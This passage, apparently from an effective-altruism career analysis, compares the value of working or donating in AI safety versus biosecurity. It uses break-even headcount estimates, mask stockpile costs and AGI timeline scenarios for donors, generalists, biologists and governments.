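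One commenter objected that Cotra compared only the chances of an existential catastrophe. AI could also determine how good the future is if humanity survives. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that the problems AGI raises besides technical alignment and biological risk matter at least as much as those two combined. If counting these problems doubled the importance of AI work, the break-even point with 160 people in biosecurity would double to 4,000.

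Cotra accepts that this is a strong reason to choose AI for people who care about such problems and are well suited to them. But most AI safety generalists work on preventing takeovers or ordinary misuse, and Cotra thinks it is fair to compare that work directly with biosecurity. Someone who writes reports on AI takeover can't justify staying in AI by pointing to the value of AI work they don't do.

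The same commenter asked whether Cotra had counted the risk of people using AI to seize power. Cotra gave no separate figure for this. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power second in its list of problems, after power-seeking AI and ahead of engineered pandemics (reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems*, 2026). 80,000 Hours also says that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on many other risks from AI.

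Neglectedness can therefore favour parts of AI work too. If an AI-assisted power grab carried the same 2% risk as biology and only 50 people worked on preventing it, the next person would do 3.2 times as much good there as in biosecurity. A generalist leaving a crowded part of AI safety should consider its more neglected parts as well as biosecurity.

Another commenter doubted that biology threatens human survival at all. Estimates of the risk vary enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000, and potentially as high as 1 in 100. At the low end, the break-even point would be 400,000 people in AI, so a longtermist who accepts the low estimate should choose AI.

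People who also want to prevent smaller pandemics would count far more biological risk, but they would have to count far more workers too, because thousands of people work on pandemics in general. The figure of 160 covers only those who focus on existential risk, so it would be a mistake to combine it with a risk estimate that includes pandemics like COVID-19.

### Work that counts as both

Safeguards that stop AI models from helping with biological weapons count as both AI work and biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie's programme funds work on them, and AI companies treat them as part of AI safety. Someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, or builds a filter to block it, doesn't have to choose between the fields.

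This overlap also affects the headcounts. Suppose that 100 of the 1,100 people in AI mainly work on biological misuse. Counting them in biosecurity instead raises its headcount to 260 and the break-even point from 2,000 to 3,250. Biosecurity as a whole is then less neglected than it seemed, though work on masks and air filters is as neglected as before.

Safeguards are especially attractive when AGI may be near, because a company can introduce one within months. However, they are less effective for open models. The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship's organisers want physical defences in place before prevention fails, and they expect the most dangerous period to come in the next 3 to 15 years. They describe biodefence as a hedge against scenarios in which AI is a major part of the threat, rather than a separate bet from AI safety.

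### Where people and money go now

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on AGI, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, but would still advise on the parts of biosecurity that overlap with AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that this would make other fields more neglected, and suggested that someone else could start a careers service for the rest of biosecurity.

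80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, a career review by Gertler and Lewis (2026), still recommends biosecurity work, though it rates biological risk as less pressing than AI safety. This is mainly because biological catastrophes are less likely to be existential and AI will probably do more to shape the long-term future. But the review considers the case for biosecurity less speculative, since pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people, and ranks the problem among the most tractable on its list. It says biosecurity may be the best option for someone with a background in biology, engineering or entrepreneurship.

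Money is less scarce than one would guess from the headcounts. By August 2025, Snyder-Beattie's programme had given away hundreds of millions of dollars and was looking to give away hundreds of millions more. Three young biosecurity companies have also raised a combined $49 million from investors. However, one commenter on Clatterbuck and Moran's post believed that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically, but gave no figures.

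Governments spend much more, but mostly on other kinds of threat. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, put total biosecurity spending at billions of dollars a year and gave a guess of about $1 billion after adjusting for quality.

US spending is also hard to predict. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut $361 million, or about 36%, from BARDA, the agency that pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs against health emergencies. It would also have roughly halved the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected nearly all of these cuts and gave BARDA slightly more than before, but the administration separately withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. Companies whose main customer is the government may hesitate to build factories when its plans change so much.

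### A donor

Biosecurity seems to lack people more than money, so a donor can't use the break-even calculation for workers unchanged. If a large funder would have paid for a project anyway, another donation mainly frees that funder's money for something else. A donor can add more by paying for things that existing funders can't easily cover alone, such as a large mask stockpile, or by supporting people while they move into the field.

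Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that a group of philanthropists could pay for the $300 million stockpile of masks for American essential workers. ProEquip, a Coefficient Giving grantee, is already working towards a stockpile for essential workers. If the masks would remove a tenth of a 2% existential risk, but the stockpile loses half its value because it is ready late, it would avert 0.1 percentage points of risk. A donor who thinks the same $300 million could lower a 25% risk from AI by more than 0.1 points (only 1/250 of that risk) should fund the AI work instead.

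AI work can easily meet that bar if good projects can absorb the money, but the bar is harder to meet if those projects are short of staff or might do harm, so the choice depends on the projects on offer. A donor who also cares about ordinary pandemics has a further reason to choose masks. Firm evidence that the masks would cost $50 each instead of $10, or take five years to deliver, would be a reason to choose AI.

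### A generalist

Generalists have the best reason to consider moving to biosecurity. 80,000 Hours thinks the field is shorter of founders, managers and operations staff than AI safety is. Biosecurity already has ideas that need to be put into practice, many of which involve manufacturing and distribution, while AI safety consists more of research, programming, advocacy and writing. Healthcare is also slow and heavily regulated, so a good organiser can save more time there, for example by cutting weeks from a six-month wait rather than days from a one-week wait.

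Generalists can do most of this work without a biology degree. One member of the mask project trained as a mechanical engineer, then went into AI safety and briefly ran METR before moving to masks. At today's headcounts, if obsolescence removes less than about a tenth of the biosecurity work's value, someone who would be twice as productive in biosecurity as in AI safety should move, even if the two fields are equally tractable. If obsolescence removes half the value, they would have to be 3.6 times as productive.

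The case for moving from AI to biosecurity weakens as others move. The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship planned to take at least 20 people. If 20 fellows stayed in the field, biosecurity would have 180 people, and the next person to join would do about 11% less good than before. A generalist should also stay in AI if their current post is hard to fill or deals with a neglected problem such as AI-assisted power grabs. The number of qualified applicants for a particular job is a better guide to whether to take it than the size of the field.

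### A biologist early in a long training

A biologist has more to gain than most people from staying in biosecurity, but long training is risky when AGI may be near. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in 20, and that biosecurity work has no value afterwards. Someone who starts a six-year doctorate would contribute nothing in the first case and 14 years of work in the second, an average of seven years. Someone who spends one year on a fellowship would contribute four or 19 years, an average of 11.5. The doctorate would have to make each year of work about 64% more valuable to be the better choice.

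If AGI were certain to be 20 years away, the doctorate would need to make each year of work after it only 36% more valuable. The doctorate also looks better if the student's research helps before they graduate, for example by testing air filters or improving detection. If people still need biological defences after AGI, the student's work in those years counts too.

Early-career researchers can contribute without a doctorate. 80,000 Hours mentions that Cassidy Nelson and Georgia Ray, before either had a PhD, did research for the Apollo Program for Biodefense, a set of recommendations that helped influence the Biden administration. Several fellowships now cover biosecurity or its overlap with AI, and Coefficient Giving offers grants to people who want to change careers. Policy and communication jobs also keep options open, because they often span several fields.

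A student near the end of a doctorate should usually finish it, since only the remaining time matters to the decision. Someone who hasn't started could try a fellowship first, or work on safeguards for AI models, where knowledge of biology is useful straight away. Starting a doctorate would make more sense given strong evidence that AGI is more than a decade away, or for a job that really requires one.

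### A government

A government has to prepare for ordinary pandemics whatever it expects from AI, and it can fund both biosecurity and AI work, so it doesn't face the same choice. Another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 is likely enough that even three years of protection before AGI can be worth paying for.

The $3.4 billion stockpile that would give every American a $10 respirator could pay for itself even if AGI made it unnecessary in five years. If it were ready in two years, it would be useful for three. At 2% a year, the chance of another pandemic in that time is about 6%. If such a pandemic would cost the country $1 trillion and the masks prevented a tenth of the damage, they would save $6 billion on average, nearly twice their cost. This estimate leaves out deliberate attacks and any protection after AGI arrives.

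A short timeline should still lead a government to favour masks, tested plans for clean air, and laws on DNA screening over defences that take a decade. It is also a reason not to concentrate on defending against a repeat of the last attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, US biodefence spending rose from about $700 million to nearly $8 billion in 2005. A congressional investigation found in 2021 that nearly half of the national stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one anthrax vaccine. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the vaccine would be useless against most pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

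The estimate for masks depends most on how many people would wear them properly. If the stockpile prevented only 5% of the damage because masks fit poorly or too few people wore them, it would save $3 billion on average, slightly less than its cost. A government could then buy masks only for essential workers, at about $300 million, and test how well people use them before ordering more.
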